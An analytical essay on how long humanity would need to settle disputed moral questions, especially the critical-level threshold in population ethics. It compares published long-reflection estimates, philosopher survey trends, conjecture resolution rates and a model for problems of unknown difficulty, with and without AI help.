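# How long it would take to work out the right values, with and without AI

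## The question and the ways of measuring the work

Philosophers disagree about what makes one future better than another. Some of them, and some AI researchers, think humanity should settle such disagreements before it makes irreversible choices, and they have tried to estimate how long that would take. Their estimates range from weeks to a million years. They may disagree about how long the same task would take, or they may have different tasks in mind. An example from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, helps show which.

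Totalism ranks populations by their total welfare. Welfare measures how well a life goes for the person living it, and a life with welfare below zero is not worth living. Critical-level views set a threshold above zero. A life above the threshold adds its excess to the value of the population, and a life below it subtracts its shortfall, even if it is worth living. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley defines these views so that adding a life exactly at the threshold leaves the population exactly as good as it was. A population of N people with average welfare Q has a value of N × Q on totalism and N × (Q − α) on a critical-level view, where α is the threshold.

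The introductory article *Population Ethics* uses two populations, A and B below, which a totalist regards as equally good. Adding a larger population, C, and a threshold of 4 shows the disagreement.

| Population | People | Average welfare | Value on totalism | Value with a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 600 |
| B | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 200 |
| C | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | −2,000 |

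For the totalist, C is twice as good as either alternative. For the critical-level theorist, it is worse than an empty world, although everyone in it has a life worth living. The verdict on C depends on the threshold, α, which totalism sets at zero. When α is below about 1.1, C still ranks first; between 1.1 and 2, it is good but worse than A; above 2, it is bad. Settling the dispute therefore requires estimating α, at least roughly, as well as choosing between the two views.

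Totalism and critical-level views both have awkward implications. Totalism implies the repugnant conclusion, that for any population, however good, some vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better. Critical-level views avoid this if they set the threshold above the welfare level of those lives, but they then imply the sadistic conclusion, that adding people who suffer can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. With the threshold at 4, adding ten people at −5 lowers value by 90 units, while adding a hundred people at 3 lowers it by 100. Lowering the threshold makes this less shocking, but Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that it also brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, because any population, however good, is then worse than some enormous population just above the threshold.

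Derek Parfit, the philosopher who first raised the repugnant conclusion, showed why it is hard to avoid just by rejecting totalism. Suppose population A has a hundred people at welfare 10, and a hundred more are added at welfare 6 without harming anyone. It is difficult to see how that makes things worse. Moving everyone to 8.5 then raises the total and removes the inequality, so it looks like an improvement. If both steps are accepted, two hundred people at 8.5 are better than a hundred at 10, and repeating the steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. A critical-level theorist can reject the first step once the added lives fall below the threshold, but must then say that adding people who are glad to exist, and who hurt nobody, makes the world worse.

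Greaves also surveys impossibility theorems, which prove that any theory of this kind must violate at least one of several principles that most people find compelling. Further work can therefore only help people decide which principles to give up.

### Why settle it before acting

People can live with this disagreement at present because it affects so little of what they do. The Global Priorities Institute (2019), a research centre at Oxford, noted in its research agenda that plausible moral theories may agree about the short-term effects of two policies but differ substantially about the long-term ones. Settling space is the usual example. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that in the initial periods of settlement, settlers would capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and that these periods could begin within years or decades if AI drives explosive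 industrial growth. If the settlers use those resources to create populations like C, the result will be worse than creating no one if a critical-level view is right. Creating A instead would lose half the achievable value if totalism is right.

The case for waiting rests on option value. Someone who faces an irreversible decision, and who will soon learn something relevant to it, does better to keep the choice open until then. The Global Priorities Institute worries that the people who eventually decide may have different values from those who waited on their behalf. Waiting also brings no benefit if nobody gets closer to the right value of α in the meantime.

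The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what is valuable. Its best-known advocates, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, would place it after humanity has made its own destruction very unlikely and before it commits itself to any large-scale use of the universe's resources. Critics doubt that this order is possible. According to the reference entry *Long reflection*, they object that getting the risk so low would itself require large irreversible decisions, such as those about global governance and space colonisation, which the reflection was meant to inform. If the critics are right, humanity needs working answers to some moral questions before the period starts, and an estimate of the period's length doesn't include the work of finding them.

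### Moral, empirical and mixed questions

Knowing all the facts would not end the dispute over C. The book *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, has a more everyday example of the same kind. Alice has £20, and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she may still not know whether she must give it away, because she is unsure about the purely moral question of how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

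Philosophers often study such questions by stipulating the facts. In the trolley case near the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, one person will certainly die if Abe turns the trolley, and five will certainly die if he does not. Real choices also raise empirical questions, and the answers can change a verdict even when nobody's moral views change. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 inhabitants of C are digital beings, and that digital beings turn out not to be conscious and so to have no welfare. C then contains 100 people at welfare 2, for a total of 200, and the totalist now prefers A. Which beings are conscious is a factual question, though there is no agreed test for it, and anyone estimating how much work ethics requires has to decide whether to include it.

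Many questions, such as how to set the welfare scores in the table, depend on both facts and value judgements. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, name two basic difficulties in scoring welfare: determining what makes a life valuable and comparing the welfare of different individuals. Both involve facts about minds and a judgement about which of those facts matter. Forethought's essay gives the main candidates for that judgement. Hedonists count only conscious experience, preference theorists count getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists also count goods such as knowledge and friendship. If the people in C live in simple bliss, without knowledge or friends, an objective-list theorist might score their welfare at 2 and a hedonist at 9. On the hedonist's scoring, C comes out best for both totalists and critical-level theorists, so their disagreement about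 thresholds no longer affects the choice.

Counting lives is another mixed question. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 4, a single long life with a welfare of 100 contributes 96. The same welfare divided among fifty short-lived beings, at 2 each, contributes −100, because each falls 2 short of the threshold. A totalist counts 100 in both cases, so they don't need to know how many beings there are. If a piece of software runs for an hour and then stops, a critical-level theorist needs to know whether each run is a new life.

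### What "settled" could mean

People who want the question settled may want quite different things.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, α may have a correct value, and the question is settled when somebody knows it. General agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient. Knutsson, a philosopher who writes on population ethics, says the main direction of the field already seems settled if one accepts his position, or one roughly like those of several earlier authors. Not all his colleagues accept it, and he may be wrong, but a realist can allow that an answer has been in print for years while most of the profession believes something else.

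Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no such independent moral truths; on some versions, what is right depends on people's attitudes. Moral thinking can still be worthwhile on this view. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues by analogy that someone who wants to make the universe as beautiful as possible should think carefully about how to do it, whether or not beauty is objective. But anti-realists need a different account of when the thinking has succeeded, and they usually draw on two ideas. Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's principles and judgements about cases fit together after mutual adjustment. A totalist who recoils from C can restore the fit by giving up totalism, or by concluding that she recoiled because she failed to imagine large numbers. Idealised reflection is the thinking that a person or group would do with more knowledge, time and ability.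 For many anti-realists, a question is settled when the answer would survive such reflection.

Realists use reflective equilibrium too, but they treat it as evidence about a truth that is independent of it, so a perfectly coherent person can still be wrong. For an anti-realist of this kind, someone who has reached equilibrium has nothing further to be wrong about. Two people might each reach a stable position with different values of α, which would settle the question for each of them without their agreeing. It may also be hard to tell whether a position is stable, because it has to hold up against arguments that nobody has made yet.

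Agreement is a third possible goal, and it may be the one that matters politically for a collective decision. Reaching it takes persuasion, and people can agree for bad reasons.

The least demanding standard is an answer good enough to act on. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord examine an approach that multiplies an option's value on each theory by one's degree of belief in that theory, then adds the results. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this favours the options that the total and critical-level views prefer, even for someone who thinks those views improbable. She must still weigh those two views against each other. Suppose she divides her belief between totalism and a critical-level view with a threshold of 4, and measures value in the same units on both. Averaging the two is the same as adopting a single threshold between 0 and 4,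 and C beats A only if that threshold is below about 1.1, which requires her to be more than 72 per cent confident in totalism. If she is 50 per cent confident and nothing she could read would take her past 72, she can choose A and stop reading. This result depends on the assumption of common units, which not everyone will accept.

These standards can give very different dates for the end of the same inquiry. Suppose that in year 5 a philosopher finds a sound argument that α is zero, and has good reason to trust it. For a realist, somebody then knows the answer. Most of her colleagues are persuaded in year 60. A planner who only needed to pass 72 per cent may have done so in year 2, on weaker arguments. The anti-realist's date is when further reflection would stop changing people's minds, which could be before all of these or never. Meeting any of these standards doesn't guarantee that anyone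 acts well. Forethought points out that decision-makers might hold the right moral beliefs and not care, or care and be outvoted.

### Time, thinking and labour

Even once we have defined what counts as finishing, "how long" could refer to calendar time, labour or serial thinking time. Calendar time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock, however much thinking happens in it. Labour is the total amount of thinking, in person-years or their AI equivalent, whether it is done in parallel or in sequence. Serial thinking time is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

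A thousand people working for one year supply 1,000 person-years of labour, and so does one person working for 1,000 years. The calendar time differs by a factor of a thousand. So does the longest chain of thought that each arrangement has room for: at ordinary human speed nobody in the large group can follow a line of reasoning for more than a year, or hand on one that took longer, whereas the solitary thinker could in principle follow one for the full thousand. (She would also have nobody to tell her she had gone wrong in the first decade, which is a reason not to treat equal labour as equally good labour.)

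Which measure matters depends on how much of the work people can do at the same time. A thousand people can look for counterexamples to critical-level views simultaneously, but a reply has to wait for the objection it answers, and a revised theory has to wait for the reply. Suppose the whole job takes 1,000 person-years and includes a 30-year chain of such steps. A thousand people would then need at least 30 years, rather than one, and most of them would have nothing to do for most of that time. Adding more people would not shorten the chain, but minds that ran a hundred times as fast as ours could get through it in under four months.

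There may also be fixed-time steps, which take the same calendar time however much thinking power is available. If part of the answer depended on how children raised in a new kind of society turned out as adults, finding out would take about twenty years, even for the fast minds.

*For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. If the work can be split into parts that are done at the same time, cheap and plentiful AI labour would be enough to make this true. If the work consists mainly of long chains of steps that must be done in order, the AI would also have to think fast. If it includes a twenty-year wait, "a few years" is too short whatever we assume about AI. A proposal of 10,000 years is equally hard to interpret unless we know how many people would be thinking, and how fast.

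### Four senses of "bounded difficulty"

Some people hope that the difficulty of moral questions is limited, so that a large enough effort is sure to resolve them. The limit could be on any of several things.

A bound on time is a period within which the answer will arrive, while a bound on labour is a number of person-years that would be enough to find it. Neither implies the other. A job that needs only 1,000 person-years will never be finished if nobody works on it, and a job that includes a twenty-year wait will take at least twenty years even if it needs hardly any labour.

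A bound on computation gives a number of elementary operations that would be enough to do the work. It depends less than a person-year does on who is doing the thinking, because a clever person may do in a month what takes someone else a career. Such a bound can still be useless. For example, a machine could in principle write out every argument of up to 1,000 characters, because there are finitely many. But with 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10 to the power 1,477 strings of exactly 1,000 characters, and the machine would still need some way to recognise a good argument.

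The last kind of bound is on what can be known at all, and it is much less reassuring than the others. Some philosophers hold that there are moral truths no inquiry could reach. If they are right, progress on α might stop after 500 years because nothing more could be found out, with totalists and critical-level theorists still disagreeing. The work would then have ended, but anyone who had waited the 500 years because they were told the difficulty was bounded would still not know whether to build C.

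## Proposed durations, from weeks to a million years

The two best-known long figures come from interviews MacAskill gave in 2018. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. On the AI Alignment Podcast, he suggested "a million years or something". *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces both passages, and MacAskill does not sound as if he calculated either figure. In its summary of its own interview, 80,000 Hours wrote of hundreds or thousands of years.

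Other people soon took up the idea. The Global Priorities Institute's 2019 agenda describes a reflection of perhaps tens of thousands of years and cites MacAskill. In the same year Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical side of AI safety, described a scenario in which humanity halts technological progress before colonising space and spends "thousands or millions of years" on philosophy. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, told a commenter that he thought the figure came from MacAskill's 80,000 Hours interview. The economist Robin Hanson later attacked the proposal, mainly because of what he thought such a delay would do to humanity. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes a passage that lists the durations given by MacAskill, the Institute, Dai, and Ord, who had written "centuries (or more)" in his book *The Precipice* (2020). These four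 estimates are not independent, because the Institute and Dai both drew on MacAskill.

Much shorter estimates appeared once people supposed that AI would do most of the thinking. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) reports that some people, in unpublished discussions, take seriously the possibility that the reflection could last only weeks. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) suggests that a few years with AI assistance might achieve more than 1,000 years of human reflection. Longer estimates have persisted, however. When Dai (2026) proposed a successor to the long reflection in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord commented that it should ideally take thousands of years.

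| Source | Figure | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 80,000 Hours interview, 2018 | 10 billion people for 10,000 years | Tiny beside a future of billions of years |
| MacAskill, AI Alignment Podcast, 2018 | Perhaps a million years | Very little time on a cosmic scale |
| Global Priorities Institute, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Cites MacAskill |
| Dai, 2019, in the post | Thousands or millions of years | Probably MacAskill's interview |
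| Dai, 2019, in the comments | "Fairly likely" at least a hundred years | His own judgement |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more | A guess, with the Renaissance as a comparison |
| Aldred, 2024 | Possibly weeks | Unpublished discussion; many very fast AIs |
| *For A Deep Reflection*, 2026 | A few AI-assisted years might outdo 1,000 human years | Cheaper computing and better AI |
| Ord, 2026 | Ideally thousands of years; millions as an upper bound | Three thousand years of past progress; the cost of delay |

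### Where the 10,000 years came from

Ten billion people working for 10,000 years would do 10^14 person-years of work. A thousand people would need 100 billion years, about seven times the age of the universe, to do as much. That figure would be alarming as an estimate of how hard ethics is.

MacAskill justified the figure by the importance of the question, much more than by the difficulty of ethics. He said that 10,000 years is nothing if humanity, or whatever succeeds it, lasts for billions. It is 0.001 per cent of a billion years. He compared humanity to a person choosing a career. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that such a person should think for at least a few minutes, or at least 0.1 per cent of the whole time. MacAskill agreed about the few minutes, and said that the equivalent for civilisation is tens of thousands of years.

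The analogy fits a wide range of durations. A forty-year career at 2,000 hours a year contains 80,000 working hours. Five minutes is about a millionth of that, and a millionth of a billion years is 1,000 years. To get 10,000 years out of a billion, the person has to think for 48 minutes. Wiblin's 0.1 per cent comes to 80 hours, or two working weeks, and the matching delay for humanity is a million years. MacAskill's two figures therefore both fit the comparison, although they differ by a factor of a hundred.

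The proposed durations also depend on how long the future is. In the second interview, MacAskill mentioned that Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, and that the stars will burn for a hundred trillion years. If humanity can spend 0.001 per cent of its future on reflection, and that future lasts as long as the stars, it can spend a billion years. A longer future therefore allows more time for reflection, even though it doesn't make questions such as those in population ethics any harder.

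### Affordable time and predicted time

The maximum acceptable delay is the longest it would be worth waiting, given what is at stake. The predicted time is how long the work is expected to take. The two can differ widely. For example, it may be worth spending a month looking for the only key to a safe full of money, though the search might take only a minute or never succeed.

Aldred drew this distinction in a 2024 online exchange with a writer called RobertM, who had apparently read the long figures as forecasts. Aldred took MacAskill and Ord to mean that thousands of years would be worth spending if it took that long to be nearly sure of the right answer, not that a serious, coordinated effort would need that long. RobertM accepted that being willing to spend thousands of years made more sense than expecting to need them.

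The original wording mostly supports Aldred. Ord's guess in *The Precipice* concerned how long it "would be worth spending" before major irreversible changes. He added that humanity could spend even longer before projects like settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach. The Global Priorities Institute went on to ask whether humanity is in a situation that would justify a long reflection at all, which suggests it was not making a forecast.

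Dai's hundred years is different because it is a prediction, though he didn't derive it from anything. A reader asked him why he thought that solving philosophical problems well enough for a "pretty good future" would take so long. Dai answered that humanity would fairly likely need at least a hundred years and was unlikely to need billions. He also said that a hundred years did not seem very different strategically from thousands or millions. Presumably he meant that nobody knows how to arrange a pause of even a century, so a longer one raises much the same problem. The difference still matters a great deal for estimating how long the work would take.

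In the same reply he said there was a significant chance that people will get lucky, and that solving the problems well enough for a pretty good future will turn out not to be hard. The prediction therefore depends on what he counts as success, and the other figures have the same problem. Ord wrote that the ultimate aim was a final answer about the best kind of future, but that humanity could act sooner if it was confident enough about the broad shape of what it was aiming at. His figure of centuries covers the time before the first bold step, and the reflection could continue long afterwards. MacAskill wanted a goal on which people with different values could converge. According to MichaelA's quotations, he was prepared to accept a compromise if some disagreements proved impossible to resolve, with one part of civilisation pursuing art and flourishing and other parts pursuing pure bliss.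 People could reach such a compromise without ever learning the correct value of α.

In the exchange with RobertM, Aldred also quoted a plan outlined by Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI safety. The plan assumes that, once human-level AI arrives, it will take 5 to 10 years to build systems that can replace human thinkers and that people can trust enough to defer to, and to give those systems enough time. Nobody would build far more powerful AI in the meantime. The systems would advise on hard questions such as what to do about AI in general, but they would not need to be able to carry out humanity's idealised reflection, so the 5 to 10 years is weak evidence of how long it would take to settle ethics.

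### What Ord and MacAskill have said since

*For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as a very exact proposal, and his comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction* support this. He wrote that critics such as Hanson attack a version that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed, in which humanity bans all new technology until the reflection is over or the technology is proven safe. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and some of those could come earlier if found safe enough. He said it was a simplification to describe humanity as first removing every danger and then reflecting. He was also wary of formalizing the process, because it might then get stuck.

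The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Aldred quotes, doubts that reflection would be a distinct phase, because people might keep reflecting far into the future as new questions came up. If so, there is no total duration to estimate, but one can still ask how long people should think before a particular decision.

Ord's recent figures are more careful than those of 2018 in that they separate how long humanity could wait from how long he would ideally want it to take. He puts the upper bound at millions of years, based on when waiting would lose an appreciable fraction of humanity's future, but ideally he would want thousands. He is optimistic because people have made moral progress over the last three thousand years, often in bad conditions and with very few of them free to think about morality. He expects humanity to work out the right values if it removes the traps and continues for long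 enough, and he gives this as a reason why the process could take a long time. That is partly a claim about how slowly moral thinking moves, so Aldred's reading does not fit it perfectly.

Dai is less hopeful. He argues in his post that, besides lacking time, people are bad at philosophy, overconfident about their ability at it, and easy to manipulate. He thinks these flaws would be hard to fix even with AI assistance. He expects fixing them to be slow, though he gives no number this time, and says it may not succeed.

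Ord also says that he imagined the reflection taking place before superintelligence, with the help of narrower tools such as Wikipedia and theorem provers, and he thinks MacAskill did too. That is hard to square with the 2018 podcast, where MacAskill said that AI systems should do moral philosophy and offer people arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgement and handed it over only gradually, if at all. His interviewer described humanity first solving the technical problem of controlling advanced AI, possibly including superintelligence, and only then turning to philosophy. MacAskill replied, "Yeah, then comes the million years of philosophy". His longest figure therefore already allowed for a good deal of help from AI, so whether AI helps doesn't fully explain the gap between a million years and a few weeks.

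MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea, "viatopia", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as any intermediate state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible. He treats the long reflection as one proposal for what that state might look like. He lists conditions it might have to meet, such as a very low risk of catastrophe and forms of debate in which better arguments win out over time, but doesn't say how long it should last.

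### What the short figures rest on

Aldred's only argument that it could take weeks is that many extremely fast AIs would probably do most of the work. He adds that calendar time is then probably not the most useful measure, which is fair, but this leaves open how much work the AIs would have to do.

*For A Deep Reflection* relies on a published source, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote. That paper's main claim is that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, that is 20 times the usual speed. The essay compares a few years with 1,000, which requires a speedup of at least 200 times. It bases this larger speedup on the expectation that computing will become cheaper and AI more capable, and it assumes that moral reflection will speed up along with technology.

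Even if the factor of two hundred is right, the finishing date depends on how much work there is. At that rate, work that would take unaided humans 1,000 years would take five, 10,000 years' worth would take fifty, and a million years' worth would take 5,000. To finish 10,000 years' worth in four weeks, the AIs would have to make progress about 130,000 times as fast as humans. Anyone who expects the whole job to take weeks must believe in a speed-up of that order or think that the job is much smaller than the older figures suggest. The second belief is easier to defend than it sounds, because most of the older figures were never meant to estimate the size of the job.

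None of the figures in the table comes from listing the open questions, estimating the labour each requires, and working out which have to wait for answers to others. MacAskill started from the length of the future, and Dai's hundred years was a personal judgement. Ord comes closest, because he appeals to a record of progress. But knowing that humanity took three thousand years to get this far lets us estimate the time remaining only if we also have some idea of how much work is left.

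## Estimating the remaining work from past progress

In the first chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill remarked on "the little progress" philosophers had made on the criterion of right and wrong after more than two thousand years of argument. To estimate the remaining work from that record, we need to know how fast philosophers are resolving their disagreements, and there has been some data on that since 2009.

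### What philosophers believed in 2009 and 2020

In November 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers sent the PhilPapers Survey to 1,974 members of 99 leading philosophy departments, most of them in the English-speaking world. The survey had 30 questions, each with two to four named answers. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that 931 people replied, or 47 per cent.

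Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with 100 questions and a much wider population of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. A change in the totals could simply reflect the wider population, so *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) bases its comparisons over time on only 100 departments, chosen in much the same way as in 2009. These had 2,407 members, of whom 648 took part.

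The two repeated questions that matter most here are about moral realism and normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome, and virtue ethicists start from good character.

| Answer, comparable departments | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
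| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Other answers on normative ethics | 32.3% | 38.0% |
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Other answers on realism | 15.9% | 14.3% |

Views on realism moved slightly closer together, though with samples of this size a shift of 3.5 points could easily be due to who happened to reply. Views on normative ethics did not move closer together: among those who chose exactly one of the three theories, the split went from 38, 35 and 27 per cent in 2009 to 36, 34 and 29 per cent in 2020. The chance that two of these people picked at random would agree fell from 34.0 to 33.6 per cent, where the minimum possible with three options is 33.3 per cent.

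Even this comparison is shaky, because the answer options changed. In 2009 a philosopher drawn to two theories could only tick "accept more than one". In 2020 she could accept or reject each theory separately, which made it easier to endorse several, and in the full sample 15 per cent of those who answered the question on normative ethics did so. The comparison puts all such people under "other", along with those who skipped the question. Deontology and consequentialism together lost 5.7 percentage points, and "other" gained the same amount. More philosophers may have come to combine theories, or the shift may only reflect the new answer options.

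Bourget and Chalmers try to get round this by measuring what they call swing, which is the change in the difference between an answer's share and the average share of all the named answers. On normative ethics the swings were −1.5 points for deontology, −0.5 for consequentialism and +1.9 for virtue ethics, so little changed by this measure either. Among people who answered in both years, most swings were under 2 points, which fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. If so, some of the movement in the profession can only happen as older members retire.

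Extrapolating from past trends would forecast when people will agree, but a realist wants to know when they will be right. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. If support for moral realism kept growing by 3.5 percentage points every eleven years, it would pass 95 per cent in about 2130. The same calculation gives no date for normative ethics.

Neither survey included a question about population ethics, so there are no figures for totalism or critical-level views. The closest is a 2020 question on well-being, which is relevant to how to score the lives in population C. Objective-list theories got 53.2 per cent, preference (or "desire satisfaction") theories 18.6 and hedonism 12.7. The 2009 survey had no such question, so the figures can't show a trend.

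### Has philosophy answered its large questions?

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers used the 2009 results to argue that philosophy has converged much less than the hard sciences. His thesis is that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions, such as what the fundamental principles of morality are, where "large" means as much as in mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period. He tests this on the questions that people considered big at the start of the period, since people are bound to disagree about today's big questions.

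On 23 of the 30 questions in the survey, the leading answer had less than 60 per cent support. Chalmers admits that a proper test would need similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, and from other disciplines. As a partial substitute, he compares the 23 open problems that the mathematician David Hilbert listed in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Mathematicians have since clearly solved around ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, while philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's.

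Chalmers thinks the immediate reason philosophers don't converge more is that arguments for strong conclusions nearly always have a premise that opponents can deny without accepting anything very implausible. The opponents then develop a more sophisticated version of their view. In population ethics, for example, a critical-level theorist answers Parfit's argument for the repugnant conclusion by rejecting its first step, and the consequences are not bad enough to make her abandon her view. Philosophers do converge on negative and conditional results, such as the impossibility theorems.

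He does not deny that there has been progress. He writes that, on an optimistic reading, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809. If these are percentage points, the average gain was half a point to one point per decade.

Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017) he replies that philosophers did answer many of their predecessors' questions. When they answer one, a new question on the same topic replaces it, often under the same name, so they seem to be stuck on the old one. Population ethics could be an example. Forty years ago it was an open question whether a theory could avoid the repugnant conclusion while keeping all the other principles people found compelling. The impossibility theorems showed that none can, for the principles they cover, and philosophers now argue about what to give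 up.

Chalmers accepts that philosophers have settled certain questions, perhaps including whether all people are equal, and that others left philosophy when physics and psychology became separate subjects. But he thinks such cases make up a smaller proportion of the big questions in philosophy than in the sciences. In *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?*, Maslen argues that nobody can currently make that comparison. Of philosophers surveyed in 2020, 46.6 per cent said there had been a little progress in philosophy and 41.7 per cent said a lot.

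Stoljar's reply is of only limited help in estimating the remaining work. If he is right, philosophers answer questions faster than the surveys suggest, but each answer may also create new work that nobody had counted. A planner who needs a value for α cares about the whole chain of questions, and she can't infer how many are left from how many have been answered.

Parfit gave a different reason not to infer much from the slow progress so far. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that religious belief had long prevented the free development of moral reasoning, and that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. He concluded that the subject was at a very early stage, and that it was too soon to tell whether people would come to agree as they do in mathematics. If that is right, most of Mill's two thousand years are poor evidence of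 how quickly ethics can progress. The lack of agreement since 1960 is not strong evidence that ethics is intractable either, because only a small profession has worked on it for about sixty years.

### How much work people have already done

The 2020 survey allows a rough estimate of how much work has gone into population ethics. Of the 1,785 respondents, 358 (20 per cent) listed normative ethics among their specialities. If the same share holds in the survey's whole target population, that makes about 1,540 people. If that many had worked in the field every year since 1960, they would have done about 100,000 person-years of work by now. If a tenth of this went to population ethics, the total is 10,000 person-years.

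Both steps use high estimates, because the profession used to be smaller, its members spend much of their time teaching, and a tenth is probably too high. But the calculation leaves out economists, graduate students and anyone who does not publish in English. The true figure could well be 1,000, but 100,000 would be surprising.

*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers divide their big questions into ever smaller technical ones, as scientists do, yet many of them doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question by taking an expert's word for it. Dividing the work this way makes sense only if philosophers rely on each other's findings. To the extent that each philosopher has to go through the arguments again for herself, some of the 10,000 person-years went on repeating earlier work.

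### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics offers a comparison with better records. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, noted when mathematicians had proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) uses these dates to estimate what fraction of conjectures remains open after a given number of years. The standard technique for this, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, also counts the years that still-open conjectures have lasted so far. These estimates closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years.

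An exponential curve implies that an open conjecture has about a 6 per cent chance of being resolved in the next decade, whether it has been open for ten years or three hundred. Nine in ten conjectures would be resolved within about 390 years. If settling ethics meant resolving ten independent questions of this kind, there would be an even chance of resolving them all within about 460 years.

Bergal warns that the sample may be biased in several ways. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make it too long. Very recent solutions are probably also easier to remember. The bias toward hard problems seems likely to affect ethics too, since the moral questions philosophers still discuss are the ones nobody has managed to resolve.

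The half-life also describes mathematics before AI was much use. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years, according to The Washington Post. A half-life in years depends on how much thinking is done each year, so it is a poor guide once that changes.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that everyone knows a conjecture is settled once its proof has been checked, whereas nothing similar marks the end of the dispute about α. So 460 years is at best how long ethics would take if its questions could be settled as clearly as conjectures.

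### Problems of unknown difficulty

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt proposes a way to estimate the chance of success when there is no good comparison. One of his examples is writing down a concrete description of our values. He assumes that people solve a problem completely once they have put in a certain amount of labour, and not at all before then, and that they don't know this amount even to within a factor of ten.

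Someone who knows that little has no reason to think the threshold is more likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 person-years than between 10,000 and 100,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore treats every tenfold range between some minimum and maximum as equally likely. This is an approximation, but it makes the calculation simple.

Suppose people have already spent 10^c person-years without success, and the most the problem could require is 10^b. The threshold must then lie somewhere in the b − c tenfold ranges between those two figures. Raising the total labour to 10^d covers d − c of them, so

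chance of success by 10^d = (d − c) / (b − c).

For population ethics, the rough count above suggests c = 4. Suppose the maximum is 10^14 person-years, the labour of 10 billion people over 10,000 years in MacAskill's scenario. A thousandfold increase in total labour, from 10^4 to 10^7 person-years, then has a chance of success of (7 − 4) / (14 − 4), or 30 per cent. If the maximum is 10^24, the chance is (7 − 4) / (24 − 4), or 15 per cent.

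| Assumed maximum, in person-years | Tenfold increase in labour | Thousandfold increase | Millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| 10^14 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 10^24 | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 10^104 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

If the 1,540 human specialists spend a tenth of their time on population ethics, they would take about 65,000 years to supply a thousandfold increase.

The result is not very sensitive to the count of past labour. With the 10^14 maximum, a thousandfold increase gives a 27 per cent chance of success if past labour was 1,000 person-years, and 33 per cent if it was 100,000. The assumed maximum matters much more. The labour needed for an even chance of success is halfway between c and b on a logarithmic scale, which is 10^9 person-years with a maximum of 10^14 and 10^14 person-years with a maximum of 10^24. If the work could all be done in parallel, 10 billion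 full-time thinkers would need about five weeks for the first and 10,000 years for the second. Changing the assumed maximum, with no new information about ethics, is enough to reproduce most of the range of published estimates, from weeks to many thousands of years.

Neither maximum is based on the difficulty of the subject, either. The first comes from a delay that MacAskill thought humanity could accept. The second is the amount of work 10 billion people could do in a hundred trillion years, roughly how long he said the stars will burn.

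The method requires us to choose a maximum. Without one, there are infinitely many tenfold ranges, all equally likely, and their probabilities can't add up to 1. The total is infinite if each range has the same probability above zero, and zero if each has a probability of zero. The method then gives no probability of success for any amount of labour, and it doesn't show that moral questions have a maximum.

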